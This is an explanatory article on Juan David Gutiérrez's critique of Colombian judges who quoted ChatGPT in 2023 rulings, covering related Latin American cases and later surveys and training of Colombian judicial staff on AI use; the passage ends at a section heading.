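# Juan David Gutiérrez on judges' digital literacy and the use of ChatGPT in Colombian courts

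## Two Colombian court decisions that quoted ChatGPT, January and February 2023

Juan David Gutiérrez is a Colombian scholar of public policy who studies artificial intelligence, its regulation and its use by governments. In early 2023 he was an associate professor at the Universidad del Rosario. He now teaches at the School of Government of the Universidad de los Andes, where he directs a master's programme in law, technology and digital society and leads a project on the algorithms that public bodies use. He also advises several United Nations agencies, including UNESCO, on AI governance, according to *Juan David Gutierréz*, a profile by St Antony's College, Oxford, where he enrolled in 2010.

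Two court decisions drew Gutiérrez into the question of how judges use chatbots. At the end of January 2023, a judge in Cartagena quoted four answers from ChatGPT in a ruling about a child's health care. Gutiérrez put the same questions to the chatbot and got different responses, the news agency AFP reported in *Colombian judge uses ChatGPT in ruling*. He called on Twitter for urgent training in "digital literacy" for judges, by which he meant knowing how a tool works, what it is suited to, where it fails and how to check what it produces. About ten days later, a magistrate in Santa Marta quoted ChatGPT in an order about a hearing in virtual reality. On 23 February, Gutiérrez published an essay on both decisions, *ChatGPT in Colombian Courts* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), arguing that the judges had treated the chatbot as a trustworthy source and had not checked its answers.

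ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage with plausible wording, one short piece at a time. The wording is often correct because much of the training text is correct, but the model does not check its sentences against statutes or published court decisions. It also chooses among likely continuations partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, as Gutiérrez found. The January 2023 version could not search the web. Its answer to a question about Colombian health law could therefore sound plausible whether it was right, out of date or made up.

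### The Cartagena ruling

The Cartagena case was a *tutela*, an action in which anyone in Colombia can ask any judge to quickly protect a fundamental right. The losing side can appeal to a second judge, and the file then goes to the Constitutional Court, which chooses some cases for review. Colombian judges decide thousands of health disputes a year this way, and this one was largely typical. A mother asked the court to exempt her autistic son from the fees and co-payments on his therapies and to make his health insurer cover his transport to them. A lower court in the city granted both requests on 7 December 2022. The insurer appealed, arguing that the boy's diagnosis was not among those the rules exempt from payment.

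Judge Juan Manuel Padilla upheld the decision. News reports and commentaries date his ruling to either 30 or 31 January 2023. The Juzgado 1º Laboral del Circuito de Cartagena's *Sentencia No. 032* (2023) is dated 30 January. A note under the electronic signature shows that the system generated the file on the afternoon of 31 January, which probably explains the later date. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), which reviewed the case, also gives 30 January.

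Padilla's own reasoning was short and conventional. The mother had stated that she could not afford the fees, and the insurer had not shown otherwise. He cited a Constitutional Court judgment of 2016 against the same insurer, in which the court had ordered transport and an exemption from fees for another child with autism. On that basis he found that the fees were a barrier to health care which a judge had to remove. Only then did he turn to ChatGPT. He noted that Law 2213 of 2022 brings information technology into judicial proceedings, and on the strength of it he decided to "extend the arguments" of the decision with artificial intelligence. He put four questions to the chatbot:

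1. Is an autistic minor exempt from paying fees for therapy?
2. Should judges grant tutela actions in such cases?
3. Is charging the fee in such cases a barrier to access to health services?
4. Has the Constitutional Court decided similar cases favourably?

All four answers favoured the child. ChatGPT's first answer was that Colombian rules exempt minors with autism from the fees, and it named Law 1753 of 2015 as the source. The second was that a judge would probably grant the action if the fees were shown to harm the child's right to health, though each case depended on its facts. The third was yes "in some cases", especially for families with little money. The fourth was an unqualified yes but cited no judgments.

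The first answer does not sit easily with the reasoning above it. Padilla had exempted the boy because the family could not pay. ChatGPT's answer exempted every autistic minor in the country, rich or poor, by virtue of the diagnosis, and whether the diagnosis brought an exemption was exactly what the insurer disputed on appeal. So the quoted text did more than restate the judge's grounds in other words: it supplied a second and broader one. (The Corte Constitucional later also found that the boy was exempt because of his disability, but it relied on other statutes.)

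It is harder to say how much the answers contributed to the outcome. Padilla wrote that he was adding ChatGPT's texts to the grounds of the decision, that their purpose was to save drafting time and not to replace the judge, and that the information would be corroborated first. He states the result and the precedent for it before he mentions the chatbot, and this order mattered a good deal when the Constitutional Court reviewed the ruling. The ruling would be complete without the ChatGPT passage. On the radio, Padilla compared the program's work to a secretary's and said that judges who put questions to it do not stop being "thinking beings". He expected many colleagues to follow his example.

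### The Magdalena order

In the second decision, unlike the first, ChatGPT's answers had nothing to do with who should win. María Victoria Quiñones Triana, a magistrate of the administrative court for the department of Magdalena, issued the order on 10 February 2023. The Tribunal Administrativo del Magdalena's *Resuelve solicitud de realización de audiencia en el metaverso* (2023) resolves a request to hold a hearing in the metaverse.

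SIETT, a consortium that provides traffic and transport services in Santa Marta, was suing the Ministry of Defence and the National Police by *reparación directa*, the action for damages against the Colombian state. Some English-language reports call SIETT a transport union, a misreading of *unión temporal*, the Spanish term for a temporary consortium. The order does not describe the facts behind the claim, but Riguera (2023), in *Metaverse Hearings Now in Session*, a post for a law review at the University of Miami, says it concerned the collection of money from fines.

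An initial hearing was due on 15 February. At this hearing in an administrative case, the judge deals with preliminary objections, fixes the points in dispute and decides what evidence to admit. SIETT's lawyer asked to hold it in the metaverse and sent the request to the other parties. The lawyer for the police accepted, saying he wanted to support innovation in the use of technology. The agent of the Public Ministry, who represents the public interest in such cases, also agreed and asked the court for help with the equipment.

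She still had to show that the law allowed it, and she spent most of the order's twelve pages on this. She cited a 1996 statute that lets courts use any technical, electronic or computerised means to do their work, and Law 527 of 1999, which defines a "data message" as information generated, sent, received, stored or communicated by electronic, optical or similar means, such as email, telegrams and telex. She also relied on the principle of functional equivalence, endorsed by the Constitutional Court in 2000, under which such messages can have the same legal value as paper, and on the principle of technological neutrality, under which the law does not favour one technology over another. The General Code of Procedure, in force since the 2010s, allows courts to conduct proceedings through data messages. She reasoned that because the metaverse works by a constant exchange of information through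 electronic and optical devices, a hearing there is an exchange of data messages and no more violates due process than any other proceeding conducted in that form.

This argument that the hearing was permissible is sound enough, particularly since every party consented. But a definition that includes the telegram would cover almost any electrical technology, and the same steps would justify an ordinary video call. The only benefit the order claims for a headset over a video call is that immersion brings people together in a single virtual space and so strengthens the principle that a judge should deal with the parties directly. Two months later, Maia Levy Daniel, a specialist in technology policy in Argentina, asked in *The Technosolutionism Trap* (Levy Daniel, 2023) why the tribunal could not have used a video platform, which makes fewer technical demands and collects less personal data.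 The tribunal had already been holding remote hearings on Microsoft Teams and Lifesize, according to a footnote to the order.

The order cites weaker sources for the technology than for the law. Quiñones wrote that she had consulted various sources before defining the metaverse as a virtual world that people enter with immersive technology. Her footnote lists three web pages, from the insurance company Mapfre, the bank BBVA and the popular technology site Xataka. The order also repeatedly calls the Oculus Quest 2 a pair of "augmented reality" glasses. It is a virtual-reality headset, which replaces the wearer's view of the room, whereas augmented reality adds images to that view. The error did not affect the decision, but a better source would have prevented this kind of mistake.

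### ChatGPT's answers and the magistrate's rules

Quiñones first warned that artificial intelligence must be used responsibly and never relieves a judge of the duty to analyse each case rigorously. She then described ChatGPT as just a language model that had recently become popular, and said the court would use it to understand some concepts about the metaverse and the conduct of the hearing there. The order reproduces three questions with their answers.

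The first question was what an avatar is. ChatGPT answered that it is a virtual character that represents a user online, in human, animal or abstract form, and that the user can customise it. The second question asked for the most effective way to verify people joining a virtual meeting or hearing. The answer listed four common methods without naming one as the most effective, stated that their effectiveness depends on the circumstances, and ended with the caution that no method is completely secure and that several layers of protection are necessary. The third question was how to verify an avatar in the metaverse. The answer was nearly the same text, with the four methods in a slightly different order, a fifth about social media, and the same caution.

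Quiñones then wrote that "on the basis of" these results the court would use verification methods that complied with the code of administrative procedure, and she set out rules for the participants. Comparing her rules with ChatGPT's list shows how much of the list she used.

| ChatGPT's suggestion | Nearest rule in the order |
|---|---|
| A password together with a code from a text message or an authentication app | A code sent by email and to the participant's telephone, to be stated on arrival; no password |
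| An official identity document, before the meeting or before the user creates an avatar | No document; participants set up their avatars beforehand and show them to the court and the other parties |
| Facial or voice recognition | None |
| A digital or electronic signature | None |
| Links to verified social-media accounts (for avatars only) | None |

Only the code clearly resembles something ChatGPT suggested. The rule about avatars is at most loosely related to ChatGPT's second suggestion, since both involve a step before the hearing. That rule does little to establish identity by itself, because the court learns what figure to expect but anyone logged in to the account could be moving it. To tie each participant to a real lawyer, the court sent the hearing link to the email address that each lawyer had entered in the national register of lawyers, a rule the order takes from Law 2213 of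 2022. The remaining rules concern practical matters such as a connection test, headsets on loan from the court, an ordinary video connection for anyone whose equipment failed, and a break every 25 minutes for mental health.

The order might well have contained the same rules without ChatGPT, because verification codes were common by 2023 and the magistrate left out most of what the chatbot proposed, including the intrusive parts. She did not record in the order why she adopted one suggestion and not the others, or whether she compared the answers with any other source on identity checks. Some accounts of the case overstate the chatbot's role. Riguera wrote that the court used ChatGPT to verify the participants' identities, by face and voice recognition among other means. ChatGPT could not do this, and the order contains no such measure.

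### The hearing of 15 February

The two-hour hearing took place on Horizon Workrooms, a free Meta application in which people meet around a virtual table as avatars. Quiñones's avatar wore black judicial robes. The court streamed the session on YouTube, where more than 68,000 people watched it, according to Bello's Euronews report *Future of justice* (2023). The magistrate told the participants that she was alone in her courtroom, her colleagues were in their offices, one lawyer was at home and the others were wherever they had chosen to be. The technology worked, apart from some dizzying camera movements and distorted gestures.

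Quiñones told a news agency afterwards that the hearing had "felt more real than a video call", because many people switch off their cameras on Zoom. Reuters' *Colombia court moves to metaverse to host hearing* (2023) also reports that she called the session an academic experiment and conceded that 70 per cent of viewers disapproved. She thought the metaverse could be useful in abuse cases, where the parties could share a space without having to see each other physically, and the head of Colombia's criminal bar association made a similar argument about child witnesses. Neither reason applied to this dispute, which was between a transport consortium and the police. Critics replied that a judge can read less from an avatar than from a face on a screen, and Gutiérrez told Reuters that very few people own the necessary hardware, which raises a question of equal access to justice. Bello mentions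 that a court in the Brazilian state of Paraíba had held a conciliation session in the metaverse the year before, so the Colombian hearing was not the world's first, contrary to some reports.

### Other Colombian decisions of 2023

No third Colombian decision from 2023 that quotes ChatGPT appears to be documented. In April of that year, Levy Daniel discussed only the Cartagena and Magdalena cases from Colombia; the only other decision in the article came from Peru, where a judge had used ChatGPT for a calculation. Nine days later, in *Judges and Magistrates in Peru and Mexico Have ChatGPT Fever*, Gutiérrez (2023) took the next examples from abroad: a Peruvian judge who had used the chatbot in an appeal ruling and a Mexican magistrate who had used it to illustrate arguments in a hearing. The count includes only judges who disclosed their use of ChatGPT. Padilla and Quiñones both put its words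 in quotation marks and printed their questions. If another judge had pasted in an answer without doing so, researchers would have had no evidence of it.

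## Gutiérrez's case for judicial digital literacy, February to April 2023

In the Verfassungsblog essay, Gutiérrez accused Padilla and Quiñones of using ChatGPT "as if it was an oracle". He did not accuse them of concealing anything, and he accepted that neither decision was simply a copy of the chatbot's output.

Gutiérrez gave three reasons against the judges' use of ChatGPT. First, the stakes in a judgment, especially one about human rights, are too high for a tool that often mixes fact with fiction. Second, the judges accepted ChatGPT's answers without checking them against better sources. Third, a judge who did check them would lose the time that Padilla hoped to save. On reliability, Gutiérrez could quote OpenAI's chief executive, who in December 2022 had called it a mistake to rely on ChatGPT "for anything important right now". Gutiérrez thought the unreliability came from how LLMs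 work and was unlikely to go away soon.

These reasons do not all lead to the same rule. He concluded from the high stakes that judges should use LLMs only when no safer and more effective option is available. Colombian judges always have statutes and case-law databases, so this comes close to a ban for legal questions. But he wrote, when discussing checking, that LLMs may support judicial work as long as someone rigorously examines whatever goes into a ruling. A judge who asks ChatGPT about health law, looks up every source in the answer and corrects the mistakes would follow this second rule but break the first.

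Gutiérrez never quite settled on how far people should rely on LLMs. In April 2023, he said they may be useful for exploring topics, summarising texts and even inspiration. In May, he said in The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in the courtroom* that nobody should use ChatGPT for anything important.

Lorena Flórez Rojas, a legal scholar at the University of Groningen, gave the strict line some support in *A judge in Cartagena (Colombia) claims to have use ChatGPT*, an early commentary that Gutiérrez drew on. Flórez Rojas pointed out that Padilla already had vLex and Legis Xperta, research tools that work with Colombian legal databases, and knew how to use them.

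### The repeated questions

Gutiérrez repeated Padilla's four questions to ChatGPT, then asked which Constitutional Court rulings supported the answers, a question the judge had not asked. According to the Verfassungsblog essay, ChatGPT invented the facts and the *ratio decidendi* (the part of the reasoning that binds later courts) of one ruling. It also cited a judgment that did not exist and made up its facts and verdict.

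The non-existent judgment is the easier of the two failures to catch, because a clerk who looks it up will find nothing. If the judgment is real but the account of its reasoning is false, the clerk will find it, and only someone who reads the judgment will notice the error.

The trial shows that people could not verify ChatGPT's answers by asking it for its sources. But it was one person's trial of one program, and it gives no error rate. None of the invented material appears in Padilla's ruling, since Padilla never asked for case names.

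The ruling itself contained an error from ChatGPT, which had named Law 1753 of 2015 as the source of the exemption for autistic children. Gutiérrez called that law "only tangentially pertinent", which understated the problem. Otálora Gómez (2023), who analysed the ruling as legal argument, identifies the law as the national development plan for 2014 to 2018 and reports that none of its 267 articles mentions autistic minors. Anyone who looked for the exemption in the law would have discovered this. Padilla had written that the information would be corroborated, but neither Gutiérrez nor Otálora Gómez found any sign in the text that it had been compared with other sources. This error is better evidence of the need to check ChatGPT's answers than the invented cases are.

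Padilla made a similar mistake in his own part of the ruling. He cited article 39 of the constitution on social security, but, as Otálora Gómez notes, that article protects the right to form trade unions. So human drafts need checking too, and we cannot conclude from ChatGPT's errors alone that it was a worse source than a hurried clerk. Gutiérrez did not compare the two.

### Were the answers "determinant"?

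Gutiérrez also claimed that in both cases the answers were "not incidental but determinant". For Cartagena, his reasons were that they took up two of the seven pages, or about 29 per cent, and addressed the legal questions that decided the case.

Philip McGrath repeats the percentage in *Avoiding Juris-fiction*, a World Bank blog post, where he writes that a pioneering Colombian judge used ChatGPT to draft almost 30 per cent of a ruling. A page count measures only the length of the ChatGPT text, not its influence on the decision, because a judge can quote a statute for three pages and decide the case on one sentence.

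If "determinant" means that the decision would have been different without the answers, the claim fails for Cartagena. Padilla's own grounds, the precedent and the family's lack of money, were enough. Gutiérrez half conceded this when he wrote that the answers were not the sole legal basis but "a key component". Otálora Gómez could not identify what they had contributed at all, because Padilla had placed them at the end instead of working them into his argument. His diagram of the ruling assigns twelve reasons to the judge and five to ChatGPT. (The count is rough. It credits ChatGPT with the precedent, which Padilla had cited himself, and credits Padilla with a sentence about the *tutela* that came from ChatGPT.)

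The weaker claim that the ruling's reasoning was defective, even if the outcome was right, still holds. Padilla expressly added ChatGPT's answers to the grounds of his decision, so a false statement about Law 1753 became one of the reasons the court gave the parties. Otálora Gómez similarly concluded that the decision was correct but its reasons were inadequate.

The claim is harder to defend in the Magdalena case. Gutiérrez acknowledged that Quiñones's three questions did not concern the substance of the dispute, but argued that identity checks still matter because due process requires that the people at a hearing represent the parties. Identity checks do matter for that reason, but it does not follow that ChatGPT's answers determined them, and Quiñones adopted only one common measure from its lists.

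### Suitability, saved time and the clerk

Padilla had justified his use of ChatGPT by Law 2213 of 2022. Gutiérrez agreed that this law and article 103 of the General Code of Procedure allow information technology in judicial work, but pointed out that the technology must be "suitable" for the task. He argued that LLMs often produce false statements, so a judge must check their text, and that this takes significant time, which cancels the time saving that was the reason for using the tool. Another objection to Padilla's legal basis is that Law 2213 deals with such things as virtual hearings and electronic filing and never mentions artificial intelligence.

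Gutiérrez's point about time is the least secure step in his argument, because he gave no timings and the work of checking varies a great deal with the question. Padilla's four answers, for example, named a single statute. Still, it is hard to see what time Padilla saved, since his other grounds were already sufficient and the ChatGPT passage made the ruling longer. Flórez Rojas wondered how long he had spent visiting the website, typing the questions and pasting the answers when he could have searched for similar cases. She added that drafting is only part of a judge's work, alongside analysing the facts and reviewing precedents.

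Padilla argued that using ChatGPT changed nothing essential. In a radio interview that Gutiérrez quoted, Padilla said that his only concern was to improve the timing of the justice system and that a clerk could have provided the same text. La Página, a Salvadoran news site, reported him as saying that judges are not stupid. He also insisted that the decision was his own and that ChatGPT merely backed it.

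Gutiérrez answered the remark about the clerk with his point about checking, and the comparison helps him more than it helps Padilla. A judge who signed a clerk's note that cited a development plan as an exemption for autistic children would also be at fault, but that judge could at least ask the clerk where the exemption came from and expect a usable answer.

Padilla made a more damaging remark on the radio when he said that ChatGPT helps judges "choose the best of these texts from the Internet" and compile them in a short and logical form. In fact, ChatGPT composed new text and had no access to the web. Someone who believes that a program selects existing texts has little reason to suspect that its answer might misstate what a source contains. Gutiérrez thought this misunderstanding showed why the judiciary needed digital literacy, and Padilla's remark is the essay's most direct evidence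 that a judge lacked it. The essay contains no comparable remark from Quiñones.

### Four standards for judges, clerks and lawyers

Gutiérrez wanted the bodies that manage the judiciary to issue guidelines, and he proposed four standards for those guidelines. His criticisms and the texts of the two decisions make it possible to assess the decisions against each standard, though he did not do so himself.

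| Standard | What it asks of the user | Cartagena ruling | Magdalena order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed use | Understand how the tool works, know its limits and risks, and make sure it fits the task | Not met: Padilla took ChatGPT for a compiler of internet texts and asked it questions specific to Colombian law | Partly met: Quiñones called it just a language model and asked general questions, but gave no reason for choosing it |
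| Transparent use | Disclose the tool in the proceedings | Met | Met |
| Ethical use | Mark clearly which passages the AI produced | Met | Met |
| Responsible use | Check the output rigorously against reliable sources and report the check | Not met: a promise to corroborate, with no record of it | Not met: no record of any check |

The essay defines "ethical" narrowly. Gutiérrez had said on Twitter that Padilla's use of ChatGPT was neither responsible nor ethical, Courthouse News reported. Padilla's use was ethical by the essay's definition, so Gutiérrez drops that criticism there and calls the judges' conduct neither informed nor responsible.

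The duty to report the check is the most demanding part of the scheme, because judges do not normally record that they opened the statutes they cite. Gutiérrez did not explain why AI text should be treated differently, but his trial of the four questions suggests it is because such text can read as if its writer had consulted the sources even when nobody has done so.

Gutiérrez also warned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves, drawing on Flórez Rojas. She argued that users who grow comfortable with a system may stop being able to notice its faults, and that some may hesitate to go against its results. She concluded that judges need training in their own cognitive biases as well as in AI. Both writers rightly presented automation bias as a risk, because the two decisions are poor evidence that it had already occurred. Padilla stated his result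 before he mentioned ChatGPT, and Quiñones ignored most of its suggestions.

### The Peruvian and Mexican cases

At the end of March a judge in Peru and a magistrate in Mexico also used ChatGPT, and Gutiérrez wrote about both in Tech Policy Press on 19 April. The local press had treated the two cases as welcome innovations.

The Peruvian judge, in a civil court in San Juan de Miraflores in southern Lima, had to divide the cost of a small child's upkeep between her parents according to their means. In a ruling of 27 March he wrote that, with ChatGPT's assistance, the appropriate technique was mathematical proportion. For example, if the father earned 3,000 soles, the mother earned 1,000 and the child cost 800, he would pay 600 and she would pay 200. The judge did not include his question or ChatGPT's answer in the ruling, and no other user could open the link to the conversation that he gave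 in a footnote. Gutiérrez therefore could not tell whether ChatGPT had only suggested the method or had also done the arithmetic, at which such models were then notoriously bad.

The case shows that transparency requires a disclosure others can check. This judge also disclosed that he had used ChatGPT, but the link he provided didn't let anyone examine what he had done. Gutiérrez inferred that the judge did not know how the tool worked, and the useless link makes that likely. The harm was probably small, since anyone who has the parents' incomes can redo this kind of calculation by hand.

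In Mexico, the Morena party had used the phrase "you know who" (*ya sabes quién*) in pre-campaign advertisements in the State of Mexico. The federal electoral tribunal had to decide whether the phrase could create an unfair advantage by suggesting President López Obrador's support. Reyes Rodríguez Mondragón, who presided over the tribunal's Superior Chamber, wanted to revoke the local court's judgment because it had not analysed the context. At the hearing on 29 March, he read out an answer from ChatGPT on his phone, which said that the phrase referred to the president and had become popular in the 2018 campaign. He had also asked about "the unnameable", and the answer was Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. He argued that if technology could now supply context and reasons so easily, a court had no excuse for leaving them out.

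Gutiérrez objected that LLMs are unsuitable for questions of fact, though he did not claim that the answer about the president was wrong. The fact at issue bore directly on what the tribunal had to decide. The magistrate also went further than Padilla by holding the chatbot up to a lower court as an example of how to give reasons. His colleague José Luis Vargas replied that he hoped this was an isolated example and not a sign of the tribunal's future case law.

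Gutiérrez ended by calling again for digital literacy. He also correctly predicted that judges elsewhere in Latin America would take up ChatGPT. In a later submission for the digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales, Lucía Camacho counts six countries in the region where judges or prosecutors have used AI, in most cases LLM chatbots. Otálora Gómez reports a more serious case in Colombia, in which magistrates in Pereira consulted ChatGPT about a driver's responsibility for a pedestrian's death before sentencing the driver to 32 months in prison. Otálora Gómez gives the date as 20 March "of this year", which from the context is probably 2024.

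### Was the technology needed at all?

Nine days before Gutiérrez's April essay, the same outlet published Levy Daniel's *The Technosolutionism Trap*. She first asked what problem the judges were trying to solve. In her view, they had used ChatGPT to answer fundamental questions about how to do their jobs, when it should at most have assisted them. She suspected two causes. One was a belief that a system with "intelligence" in its name must be more objective than a person. The other was public bodies' habit of announcing a new technology as a success in itself, which admiring coverage of the metaverse hearing had reinforced.

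In February, Gutiérrez had set the metaverse aside and referred readers to *Colombian judge holds a court hearing in the metaverse* (Flórez Rojas, 2023), which also asked whether the tool was necessary. Levy Daniel wanted guidelines that name the permitted uses, and she thought the judiciary should consult others when writing them. Her objection that a court may not need the tool would still apply if the tool were entirely accurate, unlike an objection about false answers.

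In his World Bank post, McGrath draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cartagena ruling. He agrees that judges must verify what an LLM produces, but he praises those who experiment in public and publish their prompts, because outsiders can then compare the answers with the law. Gutiérrez's own work supports this point, since he could repeat Padilla's questions only because Padilla had published them. However, the experiment involved a child's health care. McGrath partly addresses this problem by proposing to start with small claims and other low-risk matters.

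### The argument and newer models

Parts of Gutiérrez's argument concerned the ChatGPT of early 2023, which the Corte Constitucional later identified in Padilla's case as version 3.5. The point about arithmetic is out of date, because current models do sums like the Peruvian one correctly and can run a short program to check the result.

The point about invented law has also lost force, though it is hard to say how much. McGrath cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues in which LLMs gave false answers to between 58 and 88 per cent of questions about US federal cases. Those models are now several generations old, and McGrath expected such findings to be out of date within months. Many chatbots can now search the web and open a judgment before citing it, so the rate has very probably fallen. It may have fallen less for Colombian rulings than for American ones, because LLMs did worse on recent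 and obscure decisions and on less prominent jurisdictions.

A model can also get the law wrong while citing only real cases. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, list tasks at which it can fail, including choosing the correct legal framework across jurisdictions, arguing properly from the recognised sources of law and identifying a judgment's *ratio decidendi*.

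Better models also weaken the argument about time. If an answer links to the passage it relies on, a judge can check it in a minute or two and still save some time. The word "experimental" also no longer describes these tools everywhere. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) records that judges across the courts service in England and Wales now have Microsoft Copilot and judicial guidance.

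The duty to verify depends much less on the model. Otálora Gómez cites ombudsman figures showing that Colombians filed about 12,200 health *tutelas* a month in 2022. If judges used an LLM in all of them and it put a false ground into one ruling in a hundred, about 120 rulings a month would still be defective. Rare errors may also be harder to catch, since a judge who has found nothing wrong in fifty answers will be tempted to skip checking the next one. This automation bias can get worse as the tool improves.

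Judges would need to disclose their use of ChatGPT and take responsibility for their rulings even if the tool were always accurate. A party cannot contest a source that the judge has hidden, and the judge who signs a ruling is responsible for it regardless of who or what drafted it. Colombia's Supreme Court has since applied the same principle to court filings, according to El Cronista. The Council of Europe asks for human oversight, transparency and traceability in its guidelines on generative AI in the courts.

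All of this is compatible with regular use by someone who knows the tool. In an essay for the Blavatnik School of Government (2025), a writer who drafted Colombian judicial decisions describes uploading earlier rulings to a chatbot to build on them. He treated LLMs as "sparring partners" and did not expect them to have all the answers, "least of all in law".

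## Training and surveys of judicial staff, late 2023 to 2025

Gutiérrez based his 2023 arguments on four judges who used ChatGPT openly. He got his first figures on wider use at the end of that year, when UNESCO commissioned the Universidad de los Andes to design and analyse a survey of "judicial operators", a category that included judges, court staff, prosecutors, arbitrators, lawyers and legal researchers.

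UNESCO sent the questionnaire to its own network, and 563 people in 96 countries answered, about half of them in Latin America and the Caribbean. Gutiérrez and Peralta (2025) report in *Usos, percepciones y gobernanza de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* that 44 per cent had used AI tools at work and 20 per cent did so daily or weekly. Only 9 per cent worked for an organisation with rules or guidelines on AI, and the same share had received formal training. UNESCO (2024) puts the share of respondents familiar with AI at 93 per cent, which must include people who knew very little, because 27 per cent described themselves as slightly or not at all familiar.

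According to the Stimson Center's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems*, 6 per cent of respondents said they used AI output without verifying it. The survey provided some figures to support Gutiérrez's call for training, but people who answer a questionnaire about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the 44 per cent figure is not an estimate for courts worldwide. By contrast, researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of American federal judges and found that 60 per cent used at least one AI tool, according to The Law Reporters' *Majority of US Federal Judges Now Use Artificial Intelligence, Study Shows* (2026).

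### The 2024 course

In December 2023 the judicial school of the Superior Council of the Judiciary, which governs and administers Colombia's courts, invited court employees to a stand-alone course on AI. The Universidad de los Andes taught it with the school between February and June 2024. Applicants needed three years' continuous service and a clean disciplinary record. About 1,400 people enrolled voluntarily, almost 4 per cent of the country's judicial staff. Roughly two thirds were clerks and other employees, and the rest were judges and magistrates.

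The course lasted 50 hours, 35 of them live on Zoom in groups of about 60. Its first module explained what AI is and how developers build it. The second covered uses of AI in the courts, ethics, data protection, copyright and cybersecurity, and the third covered good practice, including public procurement and the auditing of algorithms. Gutiérrez taught several sessions, and the other teachers included Lorena Flórez Rojas. Participants had to attend nine of the twelve live sessions and review the recorded material to earn a certificate, and 1,227 did.

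The 50-hour course was a broad introduction. Judging by the titles, one of its eighteen sessions dealt specifically with LLMs, and two others, including a workshop, covered good practice in using AI. Any conclusions about training drawn from the results therefore apply to courses of this kind, rather than to extended practice in checking chatbots.

### Three surveys of Colombian staff

The teachers asked participants to fill in one questionnaire near the start of the course, after a short introduction to basic concepts, and another at the end. In July 2024 the Superior Council ran its own survey, open to all judicial staff whether or not they had taken the course. Gutiérrez and his research assistant, David Stiven Peralta, analysed all three sets of responses.

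| | Start of course | End of course | Council's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (2024) | February–March | April–June | July |
| Responses | 1,391 | 824 | 3,152 |
| Moderate or high familiarity with AI | 37% | 85% | Not reported |
| Had used any AI tool for work | 34% | 56% | 29% |
| Had used generative AI for work | 26% | 44% | Not reported |
| Used a free version (users only) | 79% | 85% | 42% |
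| Saw possible negative aspects of chatbots in legal work | 77% | 89% | Not reported |
| Wanted binding rules for judicial staff | 75% | 88% | Not reported |
| Wanted official rules or guidelines | 79% | 90% | 92% |

The other 63 per cent of the first group had little or no familiarity with AI. About 90 per cent (91 in the working paper's summary) said their organisation had given them no training or information on chatbots, and 93 per cent thought judicial staff should be trained. At the end of the course, 81 per cent named lack of training as a main barrier to using AI in the courts, 67 per cent named lack of guidelines, and half named the internet connection.

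The demand for binding rules surprised Gutiérrez and Peralta, who had often heard that regulation means prohibition. Their respondents seemed to want rules partly so they could use the tools without worrying whether they were allowed to. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura later cited its own survey in the preamble to *Acuerdo PCSJA24 12243*, the guidelines it adopted in December 2024.

Using free versions puts confidentiality at risk, a problem that Gutiérrez's essay on the two Colombian decisions had not stressed. The terms of most free chatbots let the company reuse whatever a user types, often to train later models, and some let it share the text with third parties. A clerk who pastes part of a case file into one can no longer guarantee that the file stays confidential. The Council has since told staff to avoid free versions.

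It is less clear how common the practice was. In the Council's survey, only 42 per cent of users had a free version, and 31 per cent had a licence from the judiciary. Gutiérrez and Peralta suggest that a pilot scheme for distributing Copilot licences explains part of the gap. The scheme can hardly explain all of it, since a few weeks earlier, at the end of the course, only 9 per cent of users had access through their employer. The two groups of respondents probably differed in other ways too.

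### Case-law searches after the course

At the start of the course, 59 per cent of the participants who described how they used chatbots searched for case law with them, which was the most common use. The figure was still 59 per cent at the end, although the teachers had stressed the limitations of chatbots and most participants knew that the answers could be false.

The models of the time often got legal questions wrong. Gutiérrez and Peralta cite a 2024 test by Arévalo-Robles and Castellanos-Cortés, who gave two versions of ChatGPT and one of Gemini more than 270 multiple-choice questions from a Colombian law school. The chatbots answered between 43 and 70 per cent correctly, depending on the model and the area of law. Developers have since replaced all three models. One participant had discovered the problem on their own, after looking up a legal provision that a chatbot had cited and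 described and finding that the text in the code was different. That person stopped using chatbots for work.

Gutiérrez and Peralta (2025), in *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary*, conclude that the judiciary cannot rely on a single kind of action, such as training, and must combine training with technical and regulatory measures. This is consistent with Gutiérrez's position in 2023, when he asked for guidelines as well as training. But he had presented digital literacy as the urgent need, and several hundred people who had taken a course in it still used chatbots for the task he most distrusted.

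Whether this counts as a failure depends on which of Gutiérrez's two earlier rules we apply. If LLMs are a last resort, the course failed on this point. If checking the output is enough, staff can search for case law with a chatbot as long as they then open the judgment. Under that second rule, the course could succeed without changing the 59 per cent figure if it led more staff to check the judgments they found.

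There is some evidence that it did. The questionnaires asked chatbot users to pick one of three descriptions of how they handled the answers:

| What users did with the answer | Start (522 users) | End (468 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked it and corrected errors before using it | 42.9% | 53.6% |
| Used it to understand the subject, then wrote their own text | 53.4% | 45.1% |
| Used it without checking or correcting | 3.6% | 1.3% |

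The 11-point rise in checking and correcting supports Gutiérrez's thesis less than it appears to, because most of it is matched by a fall in the middle group, who wrote their own text. The openly careless group shrank by only two points, from about 19 people to about six. It is also unclear whether people who moved from the second description to the first had become more careful. Someone who learns the law from a chatbot and then writes it up may or may not look at the statute first, and the survey question did not cover this. If they don't, any mistake by the chatbot ends up in the clerk's own words, where a judge is even less likely to spot it.

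The question also wasn't specific to case law, so the people who searched for judgments may or may not have been the ones who checked. Some staff seem to have misunderstood what checking involves, since 18 per cent of the users in the Council's survey said they used AI tools to check the accuracy and reliability of information. Gutiérrez's earlier test of Padilla's questions had shown how badly this can go.

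The 59 per cent figure is uncertain because all 24 uses in the published chart rank in exactly the same order before and after the course. With about 500 users in each survey, that is unlikely to happen by chance, and someone may have sorted the two sets of figures separately. Case law had such a large lead before the course that it probably remained the most common use, but small changes in the other uses deserve little weight.

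### How much the comparison can support

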